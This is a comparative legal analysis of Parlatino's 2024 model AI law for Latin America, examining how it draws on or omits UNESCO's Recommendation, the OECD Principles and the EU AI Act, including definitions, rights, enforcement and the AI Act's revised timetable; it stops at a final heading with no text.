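# Parlatino's model law on artificial intelligence compared with the EU AI Act, UNESCO's Recommendation and the OECD Principles

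## What is Parlatino's model law, and which texts did its drafters have before them?

Parlatino's model law on artificial intelligence (AI) is a non-binding text that national legislatures in Latin America and the Caribbean may copy or adapt. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino), a regional assembly of national legislators based in Panama, approved it on 5 December 2024. A legislature that wants an AI law can also work from three better-known texts: the European Union's AI Act, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the OECD AI Principles. How much the model law draws on each of them depends partly on what its drafters could have read at the time.

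### What Parlatino can and cannot do

Legislators from the region founded Parlatino in Lima in 1964, and representatives of 18 governments signed its treaty there on 16 November 1987. The treaty needed national approval, which the Congreso Nacional de Bolivia gave in *Ley Nº 1044* (1989). Parlatino's members are the national parliaments, and each sends a delegation. Committees of these delegates prepare model laws, and the plenary Assembly votes on them. Parlatino has produced more than 100 model laws, according to the minutes of its 2024 session, *XXXVIII Asamblea Ordinaria del Parlamento Latinoamericano y Caribeño* (2024).

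A model law imposes no duties on companies and gives citizens no claim in court until a national legislature turns it into a law of its own. Three days before the final vote on the AI text, Miguel Enrique Charbonet, the Cuban deputy who steered it through Parlatino's education and science committee, described model laws as a reference that each parliament must adapt to its own circumstances, according to the minutes of that meeting, Parlatino's *XLI (41ª) Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología* (2024).

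A model law can save work for a legislature with few specialist staff by providing drafted articles, a list of rights and a reading list. The aim of the AI text, set out in Article 1, is to give countries the basic material they need to legislate, whether they pass a new law, update an old one or write regulations under it. Countries outside Parlatino may use it too. But someone in the national parliament has to know that the text exists, and they may not. Ana Olivera, president of Uruguay's lower house, told the Parlatino assembly in 2024 that the organisation needed to make itself better known, even inside its own member parliaments.

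Parlatino has not tried to use the model law to impose one set of rules on the region. In Parlatino's *Declaración* (2024), which came out of a conference on AI that July, legislators stated that each nation should have its own AI policies and rules, and that states' sovereignty over AI regulation needed strengthening. They also called for an international convention on AI. Two countries could base quite different statutes on the model law without contradicting Parlatino's position.

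### How the text is built

Parlatino's *Ley Modelo de Inteligencia Artificial para América Latina y el Caribe* is 29 pages long. The credits list a team of nine, including UNESCO staff. The text begins with a short account of its origins, followed by an explanatory section called the Conceptual Note and then 13 articles. The Note is slightly longer than the articles.

The first half of the Note is about what AI is. It first discusses what intelligence is, citing dictionaries, Latin etymology and a series of psychologists, and gives a history of AI by decade. It then adopts a 2021 seminar's definition of AI as a machine's ability to show the same capabilities as humans, such as reasoning, learning, creativity and planning. A footnote credits ChatGPT with the paragraph on "weak" and "strong" AI. The second half is about ethics and consists largely of extracts, including the story of a robot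 that came third in a 2018 local election in a district of Tokyo. It gives lists of risks (bias, opacity, mass surveillance, lost jobs) and then lists of principles, including UNESCO's.

The articles are a good deal plainer.

| Articles | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Purpose, conceptual basis, and scope: the whole national territory, the public and private sectors, and organised civil society |
| 4 | Objective: countries gradually commit to AI rules, with ethics as the fundamental criterion |
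| 5 | Rights: 16 digital rights, four additional ones, and a recommendation to protect neurorights (proposed rights that shield the brain and mental privacy from misuse of neurotechnology and AI) |
| 6–7 | A competent authority, which each country defines, and 16 functions for it |
| 8–10 | Universal application, a fast legal action against violations of rights, and reparation for harm |
| 11–13 | National adaptation, procedure for sanctions, and entry into force |

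The model law leaves most of the hard institutional choices to the adopting country. Each country picks its own authority under Article 6. That authority may punish infringements, but Article 12 leaves the procedure to later regulations. According to a footnote, parts of Article 7 come from two earlier Parlatino model laws, one on science, technology and innovation and one on neurorights.

### Article 2 and the legal status of the Conceptual Note

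Under Article 2, the Conceptual Note "forms an inseparable part of the law", whereas an explanatory note normally helps readers interpret a law without being law itself. The article gives operators a wide margin of action so that they can adopt new advances as they appear, provided they respect the "philosophical and conceptual bases" in the Note, in its sources and in the references in those sources.

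Alfredo Jiménez Barros, Parlatino's technical coordinator and one of the nine drafters, explained at the committee's meeting on 2 December 2024 that in several recent model laws the committee knew it was legislating on technologies whose uses nobody could yet foresee, so it appealed to ethics. The model law protects any new application that stays within the ethical conditions written into the text. The Note therefore serves the purpose that detailed rules would serve in another kind of statute.

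Charbonet presented the text to three committees in March 2024, at a meeting minuted in Parlatino's *XL Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024). Arthur Vallejo, a senator from Aruba, asked how the model law dealt with AI in weapons, and Charbonet replied that it covered military use. None of the 13 articles mentions weapons. They are mentioned in the account of the text's origins, which is not part of the Note. The Note itself mentions them only in a list of 23 principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, one of which is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Charbonet's answer is therefore right only if the Note has legal force, and even then the principle is only an exhortation.

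Víctor López Cabrera, a drafter who teaches AI at the Universidad Tecnológica de Panamá, raised a more basic difficulty at the December meeting. Ethical rules promote good and avoid evil, López Cabrera said, but the two are hard to define because definitions vary between cultures. Jiménez Barros answered that the drafters separate morality, which is relative, from ethics, whose values hold across generations and cultures. The Note makes the same distinction. This answer seems incomplete. Even if everyone accepts that fairness is a universal value, an official or judge still has to decide whether a particular piece of hiring software is fair, and the Note offers no test for that.

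All of this applies only where a legislature copies Article 2. A country that adopts the articles without the Note gets a law with much less content, while one that adopts both gives legal status to extracts, including the ChatGPT paragraph, that nobody drafted as legal rules.

### The three outside texts

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law throughout the EU. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Argentina's congressional library, the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2025), summarises the Act's purpose as creating a regulatory framework that addresses innovation as well as ethics and rights. The Act responds to the concern that opaque, complex or autonomous systems may harm people's fundamental rights.

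UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. It does not bind them, but it offers societies a common ethical basis for judging AI technologies and for accepting or rejecting them. That basis is human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are not binding and are meant to promote trustworthy AI. The model law's 39 endnotes cite UNESCO's Recommendation and the Commission's 2021 proposal, but not the OECD Principles.

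### The drafting beside the EU timetable

Parlatino's committees were discussing AI by June 2023, when an official from Panama's government innovation authority lectured them on the technology and the need for a legal framework. Parlatino's education and science committee voted unanimously to prepare a model law when it met in Montevideo that September. The meeting took place during a summit of parliamentary "committees of the future" on 25–27 September, which drew more than 200 legislators from 70 parliaments. At that point UNESCO's Recommendation was almost two years old, and the EU AI Act was still a proposal.

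The writing took about five months. It was under way in early January 2024, since footnotes in the Conceptual Note give the number of internet search results for "intelligence" and "mind" on 5 January. On 7 March Charbonet presented the text to the committees on education, security and health, and said Parlatino would also take it to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's assembly at the end of that month. Decisiones Panamá's *PARLATINO analiza borrador de ley modelo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a press report from the same day, describes the text as a draft. After a senator asked for enough time to read it, Charbonet proposed to send it out by the following week and take comments until 30 April, and nobody objected.

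The last page of the published version is dated 12 March 2024, but a footnote to item 7.16 cites the AI Act as the European Parliament adopted it on 13 March, and gives it as the source of a passage in the item. Someone must have edited the document after the printed date. Most likely, Parlatino's team was still revising the text before sending it out that week and added the European material as soon as it became available. If so, the drafters worked with the 2021 proposal for nearly the whole period and saw the adopted Act only at the end.

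There were later chances to do more with it. The committee met again on 4 July 2024, with "approval" of the model law on its agenda. The minutes, Parlatino's *Reunión Extraordinaria de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024), record two decisions but no vote on the text as a whole. Sara Concha Smith, a Chilean deputy, asked for the rights of children and adolescents to be added to Article 5, and the committee agreed. Nelsy Lizarazo, who coordinates a Latin American campaign for the right to education, asked whether outsiders could still send suggestions, and the committee opened a new comment period until 1 September. The AI Act entered into force a month before that period closed.

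The Assembly took up the model law on 5 December, on a morning when it also dealt with four other model laws, a resolution and several declarations. Charbonet presented it and the delegates approved it unanimously. The Parlatino minutes show no debate on it and no amendments. (Their closing line misprints the year as 2025.)

The timing excuses the drafters more than it excuses the Assembly. The absence of an AI Act provision from the March text does not show that the drafters considered the final European rule and rejected it, because no final rule existed for most of their work. They did know about the proposal, however, and could have borrowed from it. By December, Parlatino's members had had the adopted European text for almost nine months, and two rounds of comments in which to use it. The minutes do not make clear whether they chose not to or never returned to the question.

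The exact wording the Assembly approved is also uncertain. A search for the December version found only the March one, so the comparison with the EU, UNESCO and OECD texts has to rest on March. The two versions probably differ in at least one way, because Article 5 in the March text lacks the children's rights that the committee agreed in July to add. This may be a small change in substance, since item 7.15 already requires the national authority to follow the treaties that protect children. (The July minutes cite item 7.5 for this, which in the March text is about informing the public of AI's risks. That could be a slip, or the committee may have had a draft with different numbering.) The effect of the comments due by 1 September is less certain, since the December minutes do not mention them. A faint hint of another change is that Jiménez Barros told the committee on 2 December that its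 recent model laws come with a glossary, which the March text on AI lacks.

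## Which principles come from UNESCO, and which from the OECD or elsewhere?

UNESCO supplied the model law's basic account of AI ethics and the wording of several items in Article 7. Nothing in the text shows borrowing from the OECD. The longest list of principles comes from the 2017 Asilomar conference, whose participants worried about superintelligence as well as privacy and safety.

### UNESCO's part in the drafting

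Three of the nine contributors had UNESCO connections. Guillermo Anlló and Eleonora Lamm worked for UNESCO's science section in Montevideo, and Lydia Garrido held a UNESCO chair in Uruguay. The credits do not show who wrote which part, so these connections alone are weak evidence of UNESCO's influence. But UNESCO's Montevideo office had also supported the earlier model law on science and technology that the drafters reused in Article 7, and at least seven of the 39 endnotes cite works that UNESCO wrote, co-wrote or published. In *Palabras del Presidente del Parlatino*, a speech to the Inter-Parliamentary Union that October, González Patricio (2024) named only UNESCO's Recommendation as an example of the frameworks the model law takes into account.

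UNESCO was an obvious first source because its members include nearly every country in the region, whereas the OECD has only four Latin American members (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico).

The Conceptual Note adopts UNESCO's definition of AI ethics almost word for word, and then lists UNESCO's values and principles:

- **Values:** human rights, freedoms and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusion; peaceful, just and interconnected societies.
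- **Principles:** proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; adaptive governance with many stakeholders.

The Note gives only the headings and refers readers to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) for the explanations. These take up 35 paragraphs of the Recommendation and include some of its most concrete statements.

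Parlatino's drafters reproduced the 16 digital rights in Article 5 from a declaration that the University of Deusto, in Bilbao, issued in November 2018. The rights cannot have come from UNESCO's Recommendation, which UNESCO adopted three years later. Article 5 therefore overstates its debt to the Recommendation by naming it first among the sources of principles on which the rights rest. The declaration and the Recommendation still agree on a good deal. For example, Deusto's right to have a person review automated decisions resembles UNESCO's view that people should be able to take a decision to a staff member who can correct it.

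Article 7.10 directs the national authority to encourage AI development along the lines of UNESCO's "humanist approach", with AI under human control, centred on people, non-discriminatory and open to verification. The model law attributes the quoted passages to UNESCO, but they do not appear in the 2021 Recommendation. They probably come from the consensus on AI and education that UNESCO published after a 2019 conference in Beijing, which the endnote to item 7.12 cites. Item 7.11, on learning with AI, learning about AI and preparing for AI, comes from a UNESCO web page on education. An education and science committee prepared the model law, and its articles follow UNESCO most closely on education.

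### What the drafters did not carry over

The Recommendation follows its principles with 11 areas of policy action, then chapters on monitoring and use. In its brochure, UNESCO says that the monitoring chapters and two assessment tools distinguish the Recommendation from other international instruments. The model law's drafters took the principles, which are the part of the Recommendation that most resembles those other instruments.

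| In UNESCO's Recommendation | Nearest equivalent in the model law |
|---|---|
| Ethical impact assessment, with testing before release for systems that may endanger human rights | Codes of conduct on assessing and preventing harm to vulnerable people (7.16) |
| Readiness assessment of a country's laws, institutions and infrastructure | None |
| No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Mass surveillance is in a list of risks; social scoring is absent |
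| As a rule, no life-and-death decisions by AI | Human review of automated decisions that affect rights (Article 5) |
| Liability rules, and no legal personality for AI | Rights to reparation (Articles 5 and 10) |
| Limits on AI's carbon footprint and energy use | Sustainable development as a general aim (Article 4) |
| Retraining and a fair transition for workers | Training in AI (7.8) |
| Protection of indigenous languages and knowledge | None |

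The impact assessment is probably the most serious omission. UNESCO asks governments to set up a procedure, particularly for public authorities, for predicting how a system will affect people. The assessment covers human rights, labour rights, the environment and effects on marginalised groups. Outsiders review the system, and the public can see the results where appropriate. Public authorities should also consider whether AI is a suitable method, and prohibit uses that would violate human rights obligations.

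Suppose a ministry wants software that flags possible benefit fraud. Under UNESCO's procedure, officials would have to look for errors and bias before relying on it. Under the model law, a family that wrongly lost its benefits could demand human review and reparation afterwards. Article 5 of the model law also obliges providers to take positive steps against algorithmic bias, but it sets no procedure or deadline and doesn't require anyone to check the work.

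Leaving out the readiness assessment is easier to excuse, because it is a service for governments rather than a rule for AI developers. UNESCO describes it as a diagnostic tool and the first step towards building a government's capacity to deal with AI. Still, one more line in Article 7 could have required each national authority to begin by finding out what its country can enforce.

The Recommendation is unusually direct about social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour to decide how to treat them: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* went too far when it followed UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos in reporting this as a ban. A national legislature could have made it one by copying that sentence into law. The sentence belongs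 to the principle of proportionality and doing no harm, and the model law's drafters copied that principle's heading but omitted the prohibition.

The prohibition arguably applies anyway, because Article 2 requires operators to respect the Note's sources as well as the Note. A court might accept this as a reason to deny protection to a social scoring scheme. But it seems a poor basis for a fine, because the authority would have to punish a company for ignoring a "should" in a document that the statute only cites.

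The drafters copied UNESCO's heading "human oversight and determination" but not the statement under it that life-and-death decisions should not, as a rule, be handed to AI systems. If they had included it, they could have pointed to it when Senator Vallejo asked about military AI.

The gap is narrower on liability. The Note raises the question of whether the manufacturer, the software developer or the owner should be responsible for a self-driving car's accident. Article 5 makes companies and public bodies responsible for decisions they take with algorithms, and gives injured people a right to full reparation, but no article divides responsibility among those three. UNESCO does not divide it either, but it asks states to introduce or clarify liability rules where necessary, and to refuse legal personality to AI systems, so that responsibility always rests with a person or an organisation.

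None of the model law's 13 articles mentions indigenous peoples, an omission that is harder to understand in a Latin American text. The drafters could have adapted language from UNESCO's Recommendation, which covers indigenous peoples' control over their own data, the danger that voice assistants and automated translation pose to endangered languages, and AI ethics courses in indigenous languages.

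### The OECD Principles: similar ideas, no sign of borrowing

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for those who build, operate or otherwise have a stake in AI:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy named in particular.
3. Transparency and explainability.
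4. Robustness, security and safety.
5. Accountability.

The OECD Principles also make five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The 2024 revision added material on misinformation and misuse, and called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

All five OECD principles have some counterpart in the model law. This is very weak evidence of borrowing from the OECD, because they also have counterparts in UNESCO's list, which the drafters copied and credited. Showing that the drafters borrowed from the OECD would require a citation, shared wording, or an idea found in the OECD text but not in UNESCO's. The model law cites no OECD document. It also lacks the more distinctive OECD provisions, such as systematic risk management at every phase of a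 system's life and the means to override or shut down a system.

The closest match is the OECD's provision that people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge its output. This resembles the human review in Article 5, but the Deusto declaration is six months older than the OECD text. The OECD text may have influenced the model law indirectly, but the law's wording isn't enough to show whether it did.

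The absence is still odd because seven Latin American governments had endorsed the OECD Principles more than four years before the drafting began. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru among the first signatories, alongside the 36 countries that were then OECD members, including Chile and Mexico. An OECD recommendation is not binding, but it is a political commitment that the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry out.

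*Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025), a survey of AI rules from a free-expression centre in Buenos Aires, points out that this arrangement is weak because it treats parts of human rights protection as voluntary when human rights law is already mandatory. A model law could have helped by turning the principles into duties.

### Three ways to define AI

The missing OECD text matters most for the definition of an AI system, because that definition determines which systems a law covers. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. This wording dates from November 2023, about two months before the earliest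 dated evidence of Parlatino's drafting.

The AI Act's definition is nearly the same as the OECD's, as González Mama and colleagues note, and the main change is that autonomy and adaptiveness move into the central sentence. The EU aligned the two on purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the Act, cites legal certainty and international convergence as reasons for staying close to the work of international organisations. It also treats the ability to infer as a key characteristic of AI and excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The OECD says that the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition too.

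UNESCO declined to give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. It loosely describes AI systems as systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour.

The model law's definition of AI, which requires the same capabilities as humans, comes from a talk by the Chilean senator Guido Girardi at the 2021 seminar, according to Parlatino's endnotes. Parlatino had already used it in its neurorights model law. The wording is largely European, however. Several sentences follow the European Parliament's public explainer, *What is artificial intelligence and how is it used?*, almost line by line. The explainer's English version has "human-like capabilities", so the stronger "same" may have come from translation. Another sentence is the European Commission's 2018 definition, under which AI systems analyse their environment and act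 with some autonomy to reach specific goals. *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), a study for the European Parliament, adopted that definition, and the model law's closing caution about speculative AI matches the same study.

The drafters did use European material here, but they took it from texts meant to inform readers, which causes problems when someone has to apply the law. For example, a program that ranks loan applicants by patterns in past repayments infers a prediction from data, so it is plainly AI under the OECD and EU definitions. Under the model law, the bank could object that its program has no creativity and makes no plans. The authority would cite the Commission's sentence about systems that pursue specific goals and would probably win, but a better definition would have prevented the argument.

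The model law may also reach further than the AI Act. A benefits calculator that applies rules written entirely by officials is outside the EU definition, but the model law could include it because the Note counts simple "expert systems" as AI. Boucher observed that the 2018 definition does not restrict methods, and that "AI" can come to mean any technique that somebody describes as intelligent. Such breadth is arguably justified, because a badly written rule can hurt a claimant as much as a badly trained model can. But a legislature should choose that scope deliberately, and nothing in the Note suggests that the drafters did.

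### The Asilomar Principles and catastrophic risk

After UNESCO's ten principles, the Note adds a few from education theory, including creativity, transdisciplinarity and *religar*, a method of joining and separating pieces of knowledge. The source for creativity is an article co-written by Verónica Violant Holz, one of the nine drafters. These principles may be useful to teachers, but it is hard to see how a company could break them.

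The 23 Asilomar Principles come next. More than a hundred researchers and other experts drew them up in January 2017 at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Parlatino's drafters took them from a 2023 Mexican book by Fabio Morandín-Ahuerma and explained each one in a sentence, which they did not do for UNESCO's principles.

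Many of the 23 cover familiar ground, such as safety, privacy and human control. The last five are about much more powerful AI:

- **Principle 19** warns against assuming upper limits on what future AI can do.
- **Principle 20** treats advanced AI as a possibly profound change in the history of life on Earth, which calls for planning and care to match.
- **Principle 21** calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones.
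- **Principle 22** requires strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves recursively, meaning that each version helps to produce the next, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.
- **Principle 23** reserves superintelligence for widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity.

Neither UNESCO's Recommendation nor the OECD's covers self-improving systems or superintelligence, so principle 22 of the model law goes further than both, at least on paper. The principle also fits poorly with the Note's definition of AI, which ends with Boucher's 2020 advice to separate arguments about speculative developments from arguments about AI already in use. What counts as speculative has changed a lot since then, and the drafters did not say whether they consider the subject of principle 22 speculative.

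Some of the nearer-term Asilomar principles have support elsewhere in the text. For instance, Article 5's right to information about the logic of algorithms supports Asilomar's call for an explanation of automated decisions. Principles 19 to 23 have no such support. No article defines a self-improving system, requires its developer to notify anyone, or requires a safety test. The authority can impose penalties under Article 7.3, but only in accordance with legal provisions, and no provision makes recursive self-improvement an offence.

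Article 9 would not help much either. It offers a fast legal action to people whose rights face actual or imminent unlawful harm. Someone worried about a catastrophe years away would struggle to show that the harm was imminent or the developer had broken any rule.

The most promising way to give principle 22 legal effect is through Article 7.3(c), which lets the authority issue general regulations to ensure the correct use of AI. The authority could cite principle 22 as its reason for regulating self-improving systems, and a court might accept that the legislature had foreseen the subject. But Article 3 confines the law to the national territory, so the regulation would do little to constrain a developer training such a system abroad. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. To make principle 22 binding, a country would have to write comparable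 rules itself, starting with which systems they cover, who must report those systems and who has the power to stop them.

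## What does the model law take from the EU, and what does it leave out?

The model law's definition of AI uses largely European wording. The law otherwise takes only one quotation, one item of Article 7 and a few references from EU sources, and it leaves out all of the AI Act's binding rules for companies. The rights in Article 5 come mostly from a Spanish university, though they can look like EU law at first reading.

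### The 2021 proposal and the ethics guidelines

The Conceptual Note quotes the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act once, in a sentence about the urgency of dealing with trends such as AI while keeping high standards of data protection, digital rights and ethics. The Commission was itself quoting October 2017 conclusions of the European Council, the EU's heads of government, as Parlatino's endnote shows. The quotation therefore predates the proposal by more than three years and contains nothing of what the Commission proposed.

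The drafters mention the proposal again near the end of the Note, as one of five works they recommend on the ethics of AI. It fits that list badly because the other four are works of ethics or cultural policy, while the proposal was a draft law with bans, compulsory checks and fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's turnover. Article 2 of the model law also requires operators to respect the conceptual bases of the Note's sources, so a country that copied it would refer its companies to a draft that the EU has since replaced.

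The other European text is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. The voluntary Guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. A list of questions helps developers check their own systems against the requirements.

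Article 5 names the Guidelines twice, as a source of principles and as a supplement to its list of rights. It also mistakenly states that the Note cites them, but the endnote to the passage lists only the university's declaration and a news item about it. Two of the four additional rights in Article 5, on algorithmic bias and on reparation, have counterparts in the Guidelines. But the right to reparation excludes harm that people bring on themselves through "imprudence, negligence, lack of skill or intent", which sounds much more like a Latin American criminal code than like the writing of the Commission's experts. The Guidelines probably had little influence on the wording.

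Item 7.15 has two older European references. One is a 1986 European Community text on the education of sick children, probably included because one of the drafters, Violant Holz, directs an observatory on teaching in hospitals. The other is Convention 108, a data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay have joined that treaty, so it is already binding on them.

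### Article 7.16 and the AI Act

Item 7.16 is the only provision that the drafters credit to the AI Act. It gives the national authority the task of drawing up codes of conduct on assessing and preventing harm to vulnerable people, and of encouraging others to do the same. The reason given is that AI systems can discriminate against people, perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination (by ethnic origin, gender, disability, age or sexual orientation) or create new ones. The footnote cites the Act without an article number, but the reason matches recital 58 and the task matches Article 95.

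Recital 58's point about discrimination concerns AI systems that assess people's credit, because a bad score can prevent someone from getting a loan, a home or an electricity contract. EU legislators used this point to justify classifying those systems as high-risk, which brings detailed legal duties. Article 95, by contrast, covers voluntary codes of conduct, chiefly for systems outside the high-risk category, and lists the protection of vulnerable people as one possible subject.

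In the model law, wording that the EU uses to justify strict rules for credit scoring supports only voluntary codes of conduct. The drafters improved on the European text by applying the reasoning to AI systems in general and by requiring the authority to produce codes, which European authorities need only encourage and facilitate.

The drafters seem to have added this passage at the last moment, which explains the choice. They could easily fit a code of conduct into the existing list of the authority's functions, but binding duties for high-risk systems would have meant redrafting much of the law.

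### Article 5 and the Deusto declaration

The University of Deusto's declaration of November 2018 has no legal force and covers digital life in general. Its 16 rights include switching off from work messages, deciding what happens to one's accounts after death, and having one's internet traffic treated impartially. Only two deal directly with automated decisions, the right to know the logic behind them and the right to have a human being as the final authority. Parlatino's drafters added some footnotes, for example to extend the privacy right to people made vulnerable by illness or poverty.

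The right to a human last instance closely resembles Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR had applied in Spain for six months when Deusto issued its declaration. Article 22 protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

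The Deusto version guarantees human review of any automated decision that affects rights and freedoms, with no exceptions, which makes it broader than the GDPR. It is also much vaguer, because it does not specify who must carry out the review, how quickly, or whether the reviewer can change the outcome. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data is responsible and normally has a month to respond.

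Both texts leave room for evasion because a bank can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then argue that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A court applying the model law would have to settle the same question with less text to work from.

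### What the AI Act has and the model law lacks

The largest thing the model law leaves out is the EU's sorting of AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web guide to the EU law, describes four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The model law applies the same articles to a spam filter and to a program that advises judges on parole.

The AI Act now prohibits nine practices at its top risk level, while the model law prohibits none by name. The EU's bans include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. The newest ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

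High-risk systems include those used to recruit staff, mark exams and score credit, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs.

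Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Providers of the other listed systems assess themselves. For certain high-risk systems, the Commission estimates that assessment costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

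The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The closest provision in the model law is item 7.3(f), which requires the national authority to keep itself informed about generative AI, along with robotics, cyborgs and many other topics.

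The Act's fines have three ceilings, and for large companies the higher figure applies:

- **Prohibited practices:** €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.
- **Most other breaches, including of high-risk duties:** €15 million or 3%.
- **Misleading information to authorities:** €7.5 million or 1%.

The model law contains no figures at all.

The drafters have a good excuse for leaving out the chapter on general-purpose models, but not for the other omissions. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Council and the Parliament added that chapter after the Commission had made its proposal. The 2021 proposal, which the drafters cited, already contained the risk levels, bans, duties, assessments and fines.

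### The AI Act's timetable after the Digital Omnibus

A legislature that copies the AI Act today would be copying some rules that do not yet apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted as Regulation 2026/1744 in July 2026. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research.

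| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
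| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems already in use when the rules for them take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If so, the extra time will not make the rules easier to apply. Because of the delay, the high-risk rules, which are the part of the AI Act that the model law most obviously lacks, still do not apply in Europe two years after Parlatino's vote.

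### The senator's question about weapons

In the exchange about weapons on 7 March 2024, Senator Vallejo pointed out that the European Parliament had taken a position on the subject and asked how the model law applied it. According to Parlatino's minutes, Charbonet replied that the text covered military use and that the region's heads of state had declared it a zone of peace ten years earlier. Ramiro Gutiérrez, an Argentine deputy who chaired the security committee, mentioned a recent addendum on AI to Parlatino's model law on firearms.

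Neither answer addressed Europe. The AI Act could not have supplied a rule, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Vallejo was more likely thinking of resolutions such as the one the European Parliament passed in September 2018, which called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, though the model law doesn't cite that resolution.

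Article 3 applies the model law to all activities of the state, with no exception for the armed forces, so its scope is wider than the AI Act's in this respect. Charbonet could have argued this, but the model law still has no rule on weapons. Article 5 provides for human review only after a decision, which is too late for someone a weapon has already hit. Gutiérrez's answer was better, although a country would have to adopt the firearms addendum separately.

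### Who enforces each text

EU member states appoint market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents and order companies to withdraw a system. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems that the same company builds on them.

The model law tasks the national authority with issuing regulations and punishing infringements, but not with inspecting companies, demanding their records or taking a system off the market. A legislature would need to add these powers, because an authority that can't see how a system works will struggle to prove that anyone broke the law.

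Article 12 of the model law guarantees anyone facing sanctions a defence and an appeal to the courts, but no article sets or limits the amount of a fine. A government might try to fix the amounts by regulation, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in *Baena Ricardo v. Panama* (2001) that the principle of legality, which requires the law to define offences and penalties in advance, also covers administrative sanctions. A company fined under a national law that copied the model unchanged would have a strong ground of appeal.

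Article 9 of the model law lets individuals bring a fast court action against public bodies and private parties. Its wording follows Article 43 of Argentina's constitution almost exactly, which establishes the *amparo*. Most Latin American lawyers would recognise this urgent action to protect rights. The constitution requires the illegality to be manifest, but the model law drops that condition, which should make cases easier to win. The AI Act has no equivalent, though it lets people complain to an authority and, in some cases, obtain an explanation.

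### A wrongly refused loan

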